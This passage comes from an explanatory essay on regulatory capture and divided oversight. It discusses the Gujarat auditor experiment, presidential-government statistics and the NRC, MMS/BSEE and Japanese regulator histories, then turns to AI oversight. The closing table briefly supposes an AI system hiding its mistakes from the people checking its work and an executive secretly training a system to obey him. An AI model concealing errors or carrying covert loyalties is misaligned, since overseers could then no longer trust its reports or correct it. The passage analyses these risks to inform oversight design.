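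- *Rechecking:* staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- *Pay for accuracy:* in the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

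Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the plants audited under the old system. The auditors of those plants did not expect the rechecks, and the results did not affect their pay.

These visits exposed widespread false reporting. For dust and other particles in chimney gases, auditors under the old system reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit. They put 73% between 75% and 100% of the limit. A reading in that band made a plant look legal without being suspiciously low. The colleges found only 19% of readings in that band and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as legal.

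The new system reduced this figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. About three in ten plants submitted no audit in a typical year, and adjusting for the kinds of plants that did submit one lowers the estimate to 19 points. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with auditors putting 39% of their dust readings in the convenient band, compared with 14% for the colleges.

Even if the new system attracted more honest auditors, that can't explain most of the change. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new system, so its reports depended on who had hired it and who might check its work.

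### From honest reports to cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

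This result is less secure than the one on false reports. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations and other samples taken there were also bad. Even so, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance.

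The regulator's use of its powers helps explain why average pollution fell while legal compliance hardly changed. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in less than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution slightly above the limit, but in over 70% of cases where they found more than ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to lose from an honest report, and they were the ones that cut their pollution.

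Gujarat split the task between auditors who measured pollution and a regulator who punished it. Honest auditors would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored their reports. Before the experiment, the regulator had treated reviewing audits as a formality because it didn't believe the audits.

### Which parts of the package mattered

The researchers introduced the first three parts (random assignment, central payment and rechecking) together because there were too few plants to test each alone, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some parts would work alone. An auditor who was paid more but not supervised could keep the extra money and go on writing what the plant wanted. Rechecking gives a weak incentive if plants can still reward a lenient auditor with more work, and random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't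 cover the cost of measuring.

Auditors' pay for accuracy started a year after the rest of the new system, so there is some evidence on its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the payments began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that paying for accuracy made auditors more honest, but the researchers introduced the payments for everyone in the new system at once, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

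Rechecking also seems to have mattered, though the evidence for this is weaker. Near the end of the experiment, some audit firms discovered that the colleges had rechecked a plant they had audited under the old system, where the firms had expected no checks. Their reports on other plants under that system then became more accurate.

Random assignment and central payment free the auditor from dependence on the plant, while rechecking adds a second overseer who repeats the same work. Because the effects of these measures are hard to separate, a government that adopted only some of them could not count on the same result. For example, it might recheck audits but still let plants choose their auditors, or pay auditors centrally but never check their work.

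Duflo and colleagues cite other studies that support parts of this reasoning. Strobl and Xia compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake, which suggests that the source of payment matters. Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. This suggests that payment and checking work best together.

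Paying for accuracy was practical in Gujarat because a second team could remeasure the same pollution within weeks. Agrell and Gautier's remedy for soft capture was also to pay for accuracy.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings benefits worth $7,300, though they call these numbers "far from definitive". The researchers assigned the auditors themselves and raised the money for the central fund. A government that made the system permanent would need another source of money, and the plants would have a reason to lobby whoever took over assigning the auditors.

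### Whether overseers make deals with each other

Laffont and Martimort's case for separate regulators fails if the regulators collude, so it matters how readily people collude. When the officials in Schikora's experiment disagreed, they usually ended up agreeing to take the bribe. But colluding was unusually easy for them because they shared the proceeds, knew each other's choices and worked together throughout.

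Han and Leal (2024) describe a harder test, in which several principals compete for the services of several agents. Each principal's payments depend on what the agents say about the other principals, especially on whether they name one who has departed from the expected offers. Although the agents could sometimes gain by telling the same lie, they told the truth most of the time. But as the game went on, they became better at coordinating on false reports as well as truthful ones.

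This fits the worry that the two supervisors in Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme, who are set against each other, might learn to trust each other. It also fits the lobbying experiment with two candidates, where the lobbyist succeeded only after repeated meetings. Designers of a check therefore need to control how long the people in it deal with each other, as well as how many there are. An experiment that lasts an afternoon may also underestimate what colleagues can arrange over several years.

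The Gujarat system made deals between overseers harder. Auditors didn't know which readings the colleges would repeat, so an auditor who wanted protection would have had to make a deal with the college in advance. The colleges were not competing for the same audits and had no share in what a plant might pay for a false report. Duflo and colleagues still warn that the colleges might begin to collude with auditors if the system ran for longer than two years. Rotating the colleges, as Tirole suggested for civil servants, would be a natural precaution, but the experiment did not test it.

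## Statistical comparisons of governments

The Gujarat experiment ran for only two years. To find out what divided authority does over decades, researchers have to compare governments that already have it with governments that don't. Persson and Tabellini made the best-known comparison in *The Economic Effects of Constitutions* (2003). They expected presidential countries to have smaller governments and lower rents, as their earlier model with separate proposers for taxes and spending had predicted.

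### Presidents and the size of government

Their main data set gives averages for 85 countries over 1990 to 1998, and another gives yearly figures for 60 countries from 1960 to 1998. Freedom House, an organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, scores countries from 1 (free) to 7 (not free). The two economists counted any country averaging below 5 as a democracy, which is a generous definition. After the book went to press, they found mistakes in the yearly data and published new tables in *Errata Corrige for "The Economic Effects of Constitutions"* (2003). Some estimates changed slightly but, by their account, none of the conclusions did.

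A country counted as presidential if its executive could stay in office without the confidence of the legislature. Switzerland is therefore presidential, although it has no directly elected president. The classification does not depend on who may propose taxes or spending, so a country where only the president can introduce a budget is in the same group as the United States.

The regressions compare countries with similar income, trade, age structure, length of democratic experience, region and colonial history, because rich countries tend to have larger governments and older populations need more pensions. After these adjustments, central governments in presidential countries spent 5.3% of GDP less than those in parliamentary countries. If chance were the only source of error, the true difference would probably be between about 1.5% and 9% of GDP. In an earlier round of the research, which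 covered 54 countries, the gap was about 10% of GDP, and the average central government spent just under 29% of GDP.

Blume, Müller and colleagues (2007) reran the book's regressions, reproduced the 5.3% figure exactly, and then added up to 31 countries that had held free elections in the 1990s. The table shows the estimated difference between presidential and parliamentary countries as a percentage of GDP, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

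| | Original sample | Larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| Central government spending | −5.3 (1.9) | −3.7 (2.5) |
| Central government revenue | −5.2 (2.4) | −2.5 (2.4) |
| Total government spending | −0.3 (2.1) | −0.4 (2.4) |

Blume and colleagues' conclusion that the effect of presidential government almost entirely vanishes is too strong for central spending. Their new estimate, a saving of 3.7%, lies well within the range of the original estimate, and the larger sample is consistent with anything from a saving of 8.5% to an increase of about 1%. It would be fairer to say that the evidence became too weak to show whether presidential government reduces central spending.

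The figures for total spending look more damaging, because they show no gap even in the original sample. Perhaps presidential countries leave more of the spending to local governments. But the replication took its figures from the Penn World Tables, a standard set of international accounts, and such figures usually include government consumption but exclude pensions and other transfers. An earlier test covering all levels of government in 40 countries had found a gap of about 12 points.

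The added countries were also newer democracies on average, with more corruption and less effective governments, and these differences may matter. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Do the Economic Effects of Constitutions Depend on the Degree of Institutionalization* finds that presidential government affects public spending only in countries where policymaking closely follows established institutions. This is plausible, since a rule about who proposes the budget can't do much if politicians ignore it. It also means that presidential government is least likely to reduce spending in the countries that most need protection from corrupt officials.

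Budget rules are another possible reason for the unstable results. *Do Budget Institutions Make Forms of Government More Alike?* (2013) argues that when these rules concentrate power at the top, presidents and prime ministers face similar incentives over the size of government. A sample that includes many presidents under such rules would understate the effect of American-style separation.

The evidence on public goods is more limited. The model predicts that separate proposers supply too few of them. An early test covered 40 countries, where central government spending on transport, education, and order and safety averaged a little over 8% of GDP. Presidential countries generally spent less, as predicted, but the difference was statistically reliable only in combination with particular electoral rules. The survey article *Political Institutions, Economic Approaches to* reports that presidential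 countries spend about 2% of GDP less on broad welfare programs, but only among long-established democracies.

Some forms of divided power seem to increase spending. Countries with proportional representation, where parties win seats in line with their share of the vote, have larger governments than countries where the leading candidate in each district wins the seat. The same survey describes a study of parliamentary democracies since 1960 by Persson, Roland and Tabellini, who attributed the whole difference to proportional representation making coalition governments more common. Coalition partners share a budget as well as power, so this looks like the common-pool problem.

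### Countries choose their constitutions

Daron Acemoglu reviewed the book in 2005. In a passage that Blume and colleagues quote, he wrote that if the results were causal, scholars had learned more from them than from fifty years of comparative politics. He doubted that they were causal because "political institutions are equilibrium outcomes", meaning that the same social forces may produce both a country's constitution and its spending.

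Suppose that very unequal countries spend 20% of GDP and more equal ones spend 30%, whatever their constitutions. If 70% of presidential countries are very unequal but only 20% of parliamentary ones are, presidential countries will spend 23% on average and parliamentary ones 28%. This gap of 5 points is close to the one in the book, even though the constitutions have no effect. Controlling for inequality would remove the gap in this example, but researchers can control only for what they can measure, and a country's political history is hard to measure.

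Persson and Tabellini had tried to deal with this in several ways. One was *matching*, which pairs presidential countries with parliamentary ones that resemble them. Matching makes the comparison depend less on the exact form of the regression, but countries that are similar on the measured variables may still differ in other ways.

They also used *instrumental variables*. An instrument is something that influences which constitution a country has and affects spending only through the constitution. One possible instrument is the period in which a country wrote its constitution, because constitutions follow fashions. It fails if the period is linked to spending in some other way, and no statistical test can fully rule this out. For example, countries that wrote their constitutions in the same period may also have become democracies or left an empire at about the same time, and either could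 affect spending directly. According to *Political Institutions, Economic Approaches to*, all these methods gave a difference of at least 5% of GDP. This agreement makes a calculation error less likely, but it is weaker evidence about causes if all the methods miss the same source of bias.

Changes over time provided a better reply. Countries rarely switch between presidential and parliamentary government, so researchers can't easily compare the same country before and after a switch, but they can compare how each type of government responds to events. Spending grew faster in parliamentary democracies between the 1960s and the 1990s, and when national income fell below its trend, spending rose as a share of GDP in parliamentary countries but not in presidential ones. The argument is that whatever led a country to choose a president long ago is unlikely to determine how its budget responds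 to a modern recession. This is only partly convincing, because unemployment benefits rise automatically in a recession, and the same history that led a country to adopt parliamentary government may also have led it to adopt generous benefits.

*Reconsidering the fiscal effects of constitutions* responds to Acemoglu. It revises the method for isolating the effect of the constitution and still finds a large, statistically significant relationship between the constitution and the size of government. The age of a democracy matters more under the revised method, and the paper finds flaws in existing records of when countries became democratic, so it introduces two new measures. The result strengthens the case that the relationship is real, but the analysis depends heavily on dating the start of a democracy, which can be a matter of judgment.

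The results on productivity are a reason to remain cautious. Using figures for 2000, Blume and colleagues found that presidential countries were about 29% less productive than parliamentary ones with the same amounts of labor, skill and capital. They suggest that presidents may be more willing than prime ministers to break constitutional rules, which would make the future harder for businesses to predict. Such a large difference could also reflect other disadvantages of presidential countries that the regressions miss, and those might affect spending and corruption too.

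### Presidents and corruption

Government spending is only an indirect sign of rents, so the same researchers also looked at corruption. An early test used a survey-based index from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organization, rescaled to run from 0 (clean) to 10 (highly corrupt). A dozen economic, social and cultural characteristics already explained almost 90% of the variation across up to 82 countries. Presidential countries scored 0.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

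The book relied more on a World Bank index of graft, also based on surveys, and found that presidential governments scored about half a point better, with weak statistical support. Blume and colleagues repeated the tests with different survey years and more countries. Negative numbers mean less corruption under presidential government, and standard errors are again in brackets.

| Index and survey years | Original countries | With added countries |
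|---|---|---|
| World Bank, 1996–2004 | −0.30 (0.31) | −0.21 (0.28) |
| Transparency International, 1995–2000 | −0.15 (0.40) | −0.29 (0.43) |
| Transparency International, 2000–2005 | −0.82 (0.46) | 0.16 (0.39) |

In the last row, adding eight countries turned an apparent benefit of almost a point into a slight disadvantage. A finding that depends this much on the researcher's choice of countries and years is not good evidence of either effect, but the estimates don't rule out a modest benefit.

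Electoral rules had a clearer relationship with corruption. Countries where voters choose individual candidates had less corruption than countries where they choose party lists. Countries with small electoral districts had more, perhaps because small districts make it harder for new parties to enter. These effects partly offset each other in a British-style system. In the book's estimates for the World Bank index, voting for individual candidates lowers corruption by 2.1 points, while single-seat districts raise it by 2.7. In these data, it seems to matter more whether voters can identify a corrupt politician and have someone else to vote for than whether the executive needs the legislature's confidence.

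### Comparisons within one country

American states share a national government, currency and federal courts, so fewer other differences could account for the results than in a comparison between countries. Some state rules also affect the same governor differently in different years, so researchers can compare a state with itself over time.

About half the US states limit how many terms a governor may serve. *Political Institutions, Economic Approaches to* describes a 1995 study by Besley and Case, who used yearly data for 48 states from 1950 to 1986. After removing permanent differences between states and changes that affected all states in the same year, they found that taxes and spending were higher under governors who could not run again than under governors in their first term.

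The rent model predicts this, because a governor who can't run again has no future term to lose. But higher spending isn't proof of higher rents, since a governor who no longer fears the voters may raise taxes to repair bridges she had neglected. Voters may also choose more carefully when they re-elect someone for a last term, which would hide part of any bad effect. Studies of Congress mostly haven't found a similar pattern. Lott and Bronars, for instance, looked at votes from 1975 to 1990 and found no significant change in how members voted in their last term.

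Term limits test whether the threat of dismissal works, which the theory of divided authority assumes. Citizen initiatives come closer to testing division itself, because they let voters propose and pass a law at the ballot box, so the legislature no longer controls every proposal. Matsusaka compared 49 US states at five-year intervals from 1960 to 1990 and found clearly lower spending in states with initiatives, with some evidence that the effect was largest where a proposal needed few signatures. Pommerehne found smaller governments in Swiss cantons that use initiatives.

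Matsusaka's design is weaker than the one for term limits. States almost never adopt or abolish the initiative, so he could not compare the same state before and after a change. Voters who dislike taxes may have demanded the initiative in the first place, which is Acemoglu's objection applied to states. Comparing states avoids many of the differences between countries such as Bolivia and Denmark, but people in states also choose their own institutions.

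### Why capture is hard to measure

These studies all measure capture indirectly, using data that governments and survey organizations already record. Each of these substitutes can mislead in a different way.

Spending is probably the worst measure of capture. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed cut in inspections would have appeared in the accounts as a saving, if at all, and the FTC's case against Meta would have made little difference to the federal budget whichever side won.

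Low spending can even be a sign of capture. In the worked example of Acemoglu and colleagues' bribery model, a president under checks gives the poor 0.50 in transfers if the elite is not organized, but only 0.18 if the elite bribes him. A researcher who saw only the budget would conclude that the bribed president was more frugal. The main finding in favor of presidential government is that it spends less, but this may be because voters restrained their politicians or because the rich bought lower taxes.

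Convictions for corruption record real misconduct, but their number also depends on how hard prosecutors look for it. Suppose one state has 100 corrupt officials and convicts 5% of them, while another has 40 and convicts 20%. The first would have five convictions and the second eight, so the less corrupt state would look worse. Dividing power could distort the count further. If rival parties control the governorship and the legislature, each has a reason to expose the other, and convictions might rise while bribery falls. There may be no convictions at all where one interest controls the governorship, the legislature and the prosecutors.

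Perception surveys avoid this dependence on prosecutors, but they measure opinions. Blume and colleagues found that the best predictors of a low corruption score were high income per person and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Rich countries may really be cleaner, or the people who answer surveys may assume they are. A country whose free press exposes bribery may also seem more corrupt than one whose newspapers stay silent.

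Surveys and conviction counts also miss most capture that is legal, including soft capture. Researchers who compare countries can't check their figures by measuring again, the way the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

Some studies of American states have measured the gap between what the public wants and what the government does, which is closer to the definition of capture. Gerber used opinion polls to estimate what a typical voter in each state thought about the death penalty and requiring parental consent for abortion. Laws matched those views more closely in states with ballot initiatives, even where voters had not passed the laws themselves. Lascher, Hagen and Rochlin, and separately Camobreco, used broader measures of policy and opinion and found no significant difference between states with and without initiatives.

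This approach works best for subjects on which most people have a view. The decisions that matter most to a regulated firm are often technical, such as how to calculate the cost of an electricity network, and there may be no public opinion on them to compare with the result. A law can also match majority opinion and still harm the minority it was supposed to protect.

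## Case histories: split regulators and removed constitutional checks

The most useful case histories of divided authority involve agencies that had to both promote and police an industry. The United States split two of these agencies, and Japan split a third. In Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia, voters instead approved constitutions that gave their presidents more power.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

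From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and make sure the stations were safe. According to a history of its own origins by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the safety work, a growing number of critics in the 1960s thought the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. At public hearings in 1972, engineers from the AEC's own staff and laboratories testified that they doubted the emergency cooling systems the AEC was ready to accept. The AEC seems to have been lenient because it wanted the industry to grow, rather than because a company had paid for its support.

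By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it. President Gerald Ford signed a law to do this in October. Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Energy Department, explain that it split the AEC into the NRC and a research agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977. In a paper now in the Ford Library, officials described this separation as the bill's second major purpose, after bringing the government's energy research together.

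The president appoints the NRC's five commissioners to fixed terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Fees from the companies the NRC regulates now cover most of its budget, but Congress decides how much the agency may spend.

Later reviews were mixed. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived at the NRC. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year so that its owner could look for cracks, but the NRC let it run until February 2002. Workers soon found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that managers had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, and it had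 all the legal authority it needed to order the shutdown.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety. The order gives the NRC back part of the promotional role that Congress took away from the regulator in 1974. Another order let the Energy Department, which had inherited the AEC's promotional work, authorize some test reactors itself. In June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's commissioners. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the FTC makes such dismissals easier to defend.

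### The Minerals Management Service

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue, issued drilling permits and inspected the rigs. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and releasing more than four million barrels of oil.

President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate. It found that MMS had to speed up offshore development while protecting workers and the sea, and that pressure for revenue and quick permits had pushed it toward development. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commissioners: "From birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling." The agency's budget for leasing and regulation had fallen or stayed flat for 20 years while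 deepwater production boomed.

The commissioners also described two safety rules that MMS wanted and the industry resisted. The first required companies to run a documented safety management system, and MMS adopted it only in September 2010, after the explosion. The second would have required them to report more data on accidents, but MMS abandoned it when the White House budget office agreed with the industry that it would cost too much. The industry won that dispute by appealing to officials above the regulator, as Meta later tried to do with the FTC, and a separate safety agency would have faced the same budget office.

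*Island Operating Company, et. al* (Kendall, 2010) provides the most vivid evidence of capture. Interior's acting inspector general released this report of an investigation that began before the disaster. Inspectors at the MMS office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted meals, hunting trips and places in shooting contests from companies they regulated. One told an oil company employee by email that he took gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". In the summer of 2008 an inspector made four inspections of Island Operating's platforms while negotiating for a job he then took at the company. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges.

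Separating leasing from safety would probably not have prevented any of this. "Obviously, we're all oil industry," the district manager told investigators. Many inspectors had grown up with the people they inspected and had worked on the same platforms, and a new safety agency would have needed to hire from the same towns. The gifts had also mostly stopped by 2010, and one dismissal seems to have done more to stop them than any reorganization. The investigators traced the change to January 2007, when MMS dismissed a regional supervisor for accepting a gift from a drilling contractor.

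Interior divided MMS into three. One office collected the revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) inspected the rigs. The National Commission thought the plan was a significant improvement but didn't do enough to protect safety work from pressure to produce more oil. It wanted an independent safety agency within Interior, led by someone with an engineering background. The president would appoint this director for five or six years, with the Senate's consent. The commission also wanted the industry's fees to pay for regulation, since inspection fees covered about 3% of the budget at the time. Interior did not go that far. The secretary chose the heads of both bureaus, who had no fixed terms and answered to the same assistant secretary.

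The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) that BSEE had still not fixed weaknesses in investigation, environmental compliance and enforcement that inquiries had identified after the spill. BSEE also had no defined criteria for deciding when to take enforcement action. A year later GAO blamed a lack of commitment among BSEE's leaders. GAO removed offshore restructuring from its list of high-risk programs in 2021, according to the industry association Energy Workforce's *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List* (2021). The new structure took about ten years to satisfy the auditors, and it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the structure and how much from the auditors' pressure.

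Both agencies still had problems after the split. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* describes widespread delays in removing old wells and platforms. BSEE was not enforcing the deadlines, and BOEM was not making sure that companies could pay for the work.

### The merger of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that put leasing and safety back in one bureau. He argued in the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* that having two bureaus had duplicated managers and computer systems, and that reviews of the disaster had traced it mainly to mistakes by companies, not to the way MMS was organized. He also said that all the safety rules adopted since 2010 would stay in force.

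The commissioners blamed the Deepwater Horizon blowout on mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. They also concluded that the government needed to fundamentally restructure its oversight to give regulators political autonomy.

Burgum left the revenue office separate to avoid conflicts of interest, so he evidently accepts that separation can be useful. He seems to see a conflict only between collecting revenue and regulating, whereas the commissioners also saw one between leasing and safety. Under the order, the new bureau is to support the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, and an official who must lease more seabed will also supervise the inspectors. The new director has nine months to settle the bureau's structure, including clear lines of authority for safety enforcement, and a year to report on inspections.

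*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators of offshore regulation have warned that the merger could weaken safety oversight. Democratic lawmakers have asked GAO to examine it. According to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Huffman), the administration also wants to cut the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20%. Such a cut could matter more than the merger, because the department carries out about 12,000 offshore inspections a year.

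### Japan's nuclear regulator

Before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the economy and industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The Japanese parliament's commission of inquiry reported in July 2012 that the accident resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power.

Much of what the commission described was soft capture. The companies knew more than the regulators and used that advantage to delay or weaken new rules. Regulators had told the companies they need not plan for a long loss of all electric power, and had then asked them to write the justification. The tsunami later caused such a loss at Fukushima.

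Parliament created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in September 2012 and placed it under the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five members for five years with the consent of both chambers, and the state budget funds the agency. Most of the first staff came from the old agency, so the law restricted their return to ministries that promote nuclear power. This addressed the revolving door, which the American reforms had mostly left alone.

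Reviewers from the International Atomic Energy Agency praised the NRA's independence in 2016 but said it needed more skilled staff and more freedom to inspect plants. In November 2024 the NRA refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga 2 plant. During its review of the plant, the NRA had caught the owner rewriting records of rock samples.

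The industry ministry regained some authority in 2023, when parliament moved the limit on how long a reactor may operate out of the NRA's law and into one that the ministry administers. One of the NRA's five members had voted against the plan. The NRA still relies on companies for much of its data. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it might have selected data that understated the earthquake risk at its Hamaoka plant, and the NRA halted its review of the plant.

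### Voters who approved weaker checks

Hugo Chávez won the Venezuelan presidency in 1998 and organized an assembly to rewrite the constitution. The new text abolished one of the two legislative chambers and gave the president more economic powers. In December 1999, 72% of voters approved it, but fewer than half of registered voters took part. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Chávez then gained the right to rule by decree for a year in 2000, for 18 months in 2007, and for another 18 months in 2010.

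Ecuador's 2008 constitution, which won 64% of the vote, let Rafael Correa take monetary policy from the central bank, suspend the legislature and run for two more terms. Bolivia's 2009 constitution, which won 61%, freed Evo Morales from his one-term limit. But his party lacked the two-thirds majority it needed in the constitutional assembly, so he did not get the single-chamber legislature or unlimited re-election he wanted. By requiring wide consent, the two-thirds rule preserved some of Bolivia's checks while politicians rewrote others.

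To support their bribery model, Acemoglu and colleagues cite a good deal of evidence that supporters wanted to break the power of an "oligarchy". But they concede that the presidents never argued in their speeches that checks made presidents cheap to bribe. Supporters often complained that the oligarchy controlled the legislature, which is a different problem, because an elite that already controls a veto player doesn't need to bribe the president.

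Forteza and Pereyra offer a rival explanation, that voters wanted faster reform. As evidence, they note that the presidents campaigned hard for special powers, and that the presidents' supporters often saw the courts as another obstacle and dismissed corruption cases as an excuse. They also quote the political scientist Julio Carrión, who argued that Peru's crisis around 1990 persuaded many people that the country "cannot afford" democracy. A severe crisis could make voters accept a strong president whether or not they feared bribery.

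The referendums don't show whether voters supported the new presidential powers, since each constitution had at least 350 articles and voters had to accept or reject them all together. A Bolivian might have voted yes for indigenous rights while disliking the president's new powers. Later votes on narrower questions were less favorable to presidents. In 2007 Venezuelans rejected a package that included unlimited re-election, though in 2009 about 55% of voters approved unlimited re-election on its own. In 2016 Bolivians voted against letting Morales run again, and 64% of Ecuadorians voted to restore term limits in 2018.

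Some later events fit the warnings about unchecked presidents. Chávez's allies enlarged the supreme court in 2004 and filled the new seats. After the opposition won the legislature in 2015, the court blocked its laws, and in 2017 it briefly claimed the legislature's powers. Bolivia's constitutional court let Morales run in 2019 despite the referendum he had lost, and he resigned that year after a disputed election. An Ecuadorian court convicted Correa in 2020 of taking bribes from companies seeking public contracts, a case he calls political persecution. If the verdict is sound, a powerful president was not too expensive to bribe, although contractors want something different from an elite that hopes to avoid taxes.

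Poverty also fell in all three countries for several years after the new constitutions, as supporters had hoped. But oil and gas prices were high for much of that time, so the governments would have had more to spend under any constitution.

### Appointment, money, information and the power to stop

A useful way to compare these cases is to ask who appoints the overseer, who pays for it, whether it has its own information, and whether it can stop what it oversees. The table gives the answers for the three safety regulators.

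| Regulator | Appointment | Money | Information | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, from 1975 | President and Senate, for fixed terms | Mostly industry fees, within limits set by Congress | Its own inspectors and the companies' data | Yes, but it delayed at Davis-Besse |
| BSEE, 2011–2026 | Interior Secretary | Congress and some industry fees | Its own inspectors and the companies' data | Yes, but without clear criteria for enforcement |
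| NRA, from 2012 | Prime minister and both chambers, for fixed terms | State budget | Mostly the companies' surveys, which its staff check | Yes, and it refused Tsuruga 2 |

All three regulators could stop dangerous work, so their legal powers do not explain the differences between them. BSEE had the weakest protection on appointment and was the only one that a minister could abolish by signing an order to merge it into another body. Congress created the NRC by law and only Congress can abolish it, but the president has changed much of what it does without a new law.

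The effect of industry funding on a regulator's independence is less clear. Industry fees protect a regulator from budget cuts only if it can spend them without anyone's approval, and the NRC can't. A regulator might also worry about losing the companies that pay the fees, but they can't switch regulators the way the plants in Gujarat could switch auditors.

Information is the weakest point in all three cases. The company usually has the only detailed survey of a fault beneath a reactor, and dividing an agency doesn't change that. The NRA did best at Tsuruga, where its staff checked the company's records closely enough to notice that they had been changed.

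Venezuela's voters still elected the legislature separately from the president, but separate elections gave little protection by themselves. The legislature lost the power to stop the president when it let him rule by decree, and it could not easily get that power back once his allies had filled the supreme court.

### Why these histories cannot isolate the effect of separation

Governments usually divide a regulator just after a disaster, when they are making many other changes too. When the Interior Department split its offshore drilling regulator after Deepwater Horizon, it also tightened the rules on well control and blowout preventers, required safety management systems and expanded inspections. If drilling became safer, any of these changes could have been the reason. The companies had also seen what the accident cost BP, and might have become more careful even under the old agency.

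Disasters are also too rare for their number to show whether splitting the regulator reduced the risk. MMS lasted 28 years and had one blowout on the scale of Deepwater Horizon, which suggests a chance of roughly 1 in 28 each year. If the split had not changed that chance, the Gulf would have had a 58% probability of getting through the next 15 years without another such blowout. That probability would fall below 5% only after more than 80 years.

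Smaller accidents are common enough to be more useful. Companies reported 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009, or between five and six a year, so if the rate halved, the change would show up within a few years. But the National Commission found that before the spill, companies had no legal duty to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas, and it suspected that they underreported injuries. A regulator that demands better reports will record more accidents even if fewer happen.

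The 2026 merger reverses the split, but it won't provide a clean test either, because Interior is also adding seabed minerals to the bureau's work and proposing to cut its staff. A better comparison would need several similar agencies, only some of which were split, and consistent records from all of them before and after.

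## The case for and against applying separation of powers to AI oversight

A government can oversee an AI company much as it oversees an oil company. Overseeing an AI system is different because the system is software that its developer can copy, retrain or switch off, and it may come to do things its overseers can't understand. People who argue for dividing oversight often conflate the two, so it helps to start with who is supposed to control whom.

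### Who might capture what

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan. The system is an agent, and several parties have some claim to direct it. The developer trained it and can retrain it. The bank pays for it and writes its instructions. Applicants expect it to treat them honestly, and the state expects it to obey lending laws. People in a neighborhood where it rarely approves loans also have a stake in its decisions, though they may never deal with it. The developer is also an agent, and its principals are investors, customers and governments.

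Capture could come from at least four directions:

| Who might take control | What capture could look like | Who might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A company | A developer supplies the only safety tests, and the regulator accepts them | Courts, independent testers, customers, the company's own safety staff |
| A government | Officials press a developer to make its system favor the ruling party | Courts, the legislature, the developer and its employees |
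| An insider | An executive secretly has a system trained to follow his orders | Colleagues who must approve changes, outside auditors |
| The AI system | A system hides its mistakes from the people checking its work | The developer, the firm using the system, other AI models |

The same body can protect against one kind of capture and be the source of another. A developer with firm control over its system can stop the system from hiding mistakes, and can refuse an improper order from a government. But that control also makes it easier for the developer, or one of its executives, to use the system for private ends. Similarly, a state that can inspect every AI company closely is well placed to pressure them. A reform that makes one kind of capture harder can therefore make another easier.

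### What the proposals would divide

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from the law that governs people who act for others, such as lawyers and trustees. Most of them act for more than one principal, and the law can require a trustee with several beneficiaries to treat them impartially. Kolt argues that an AI agent shouldn't be loyal only to its user, because nobody would then protect third parties. An AI agent that runs an online shop, for example, might make money for its owner by charging unfair prices or buying goods that do great environmental damage. The proposal would divide the agent's loyalty without giving anyone a veto. Kolt leaves open how to settle conflicts, such as when a buyer's AI agent bargains with a seller's and the same company operates both.

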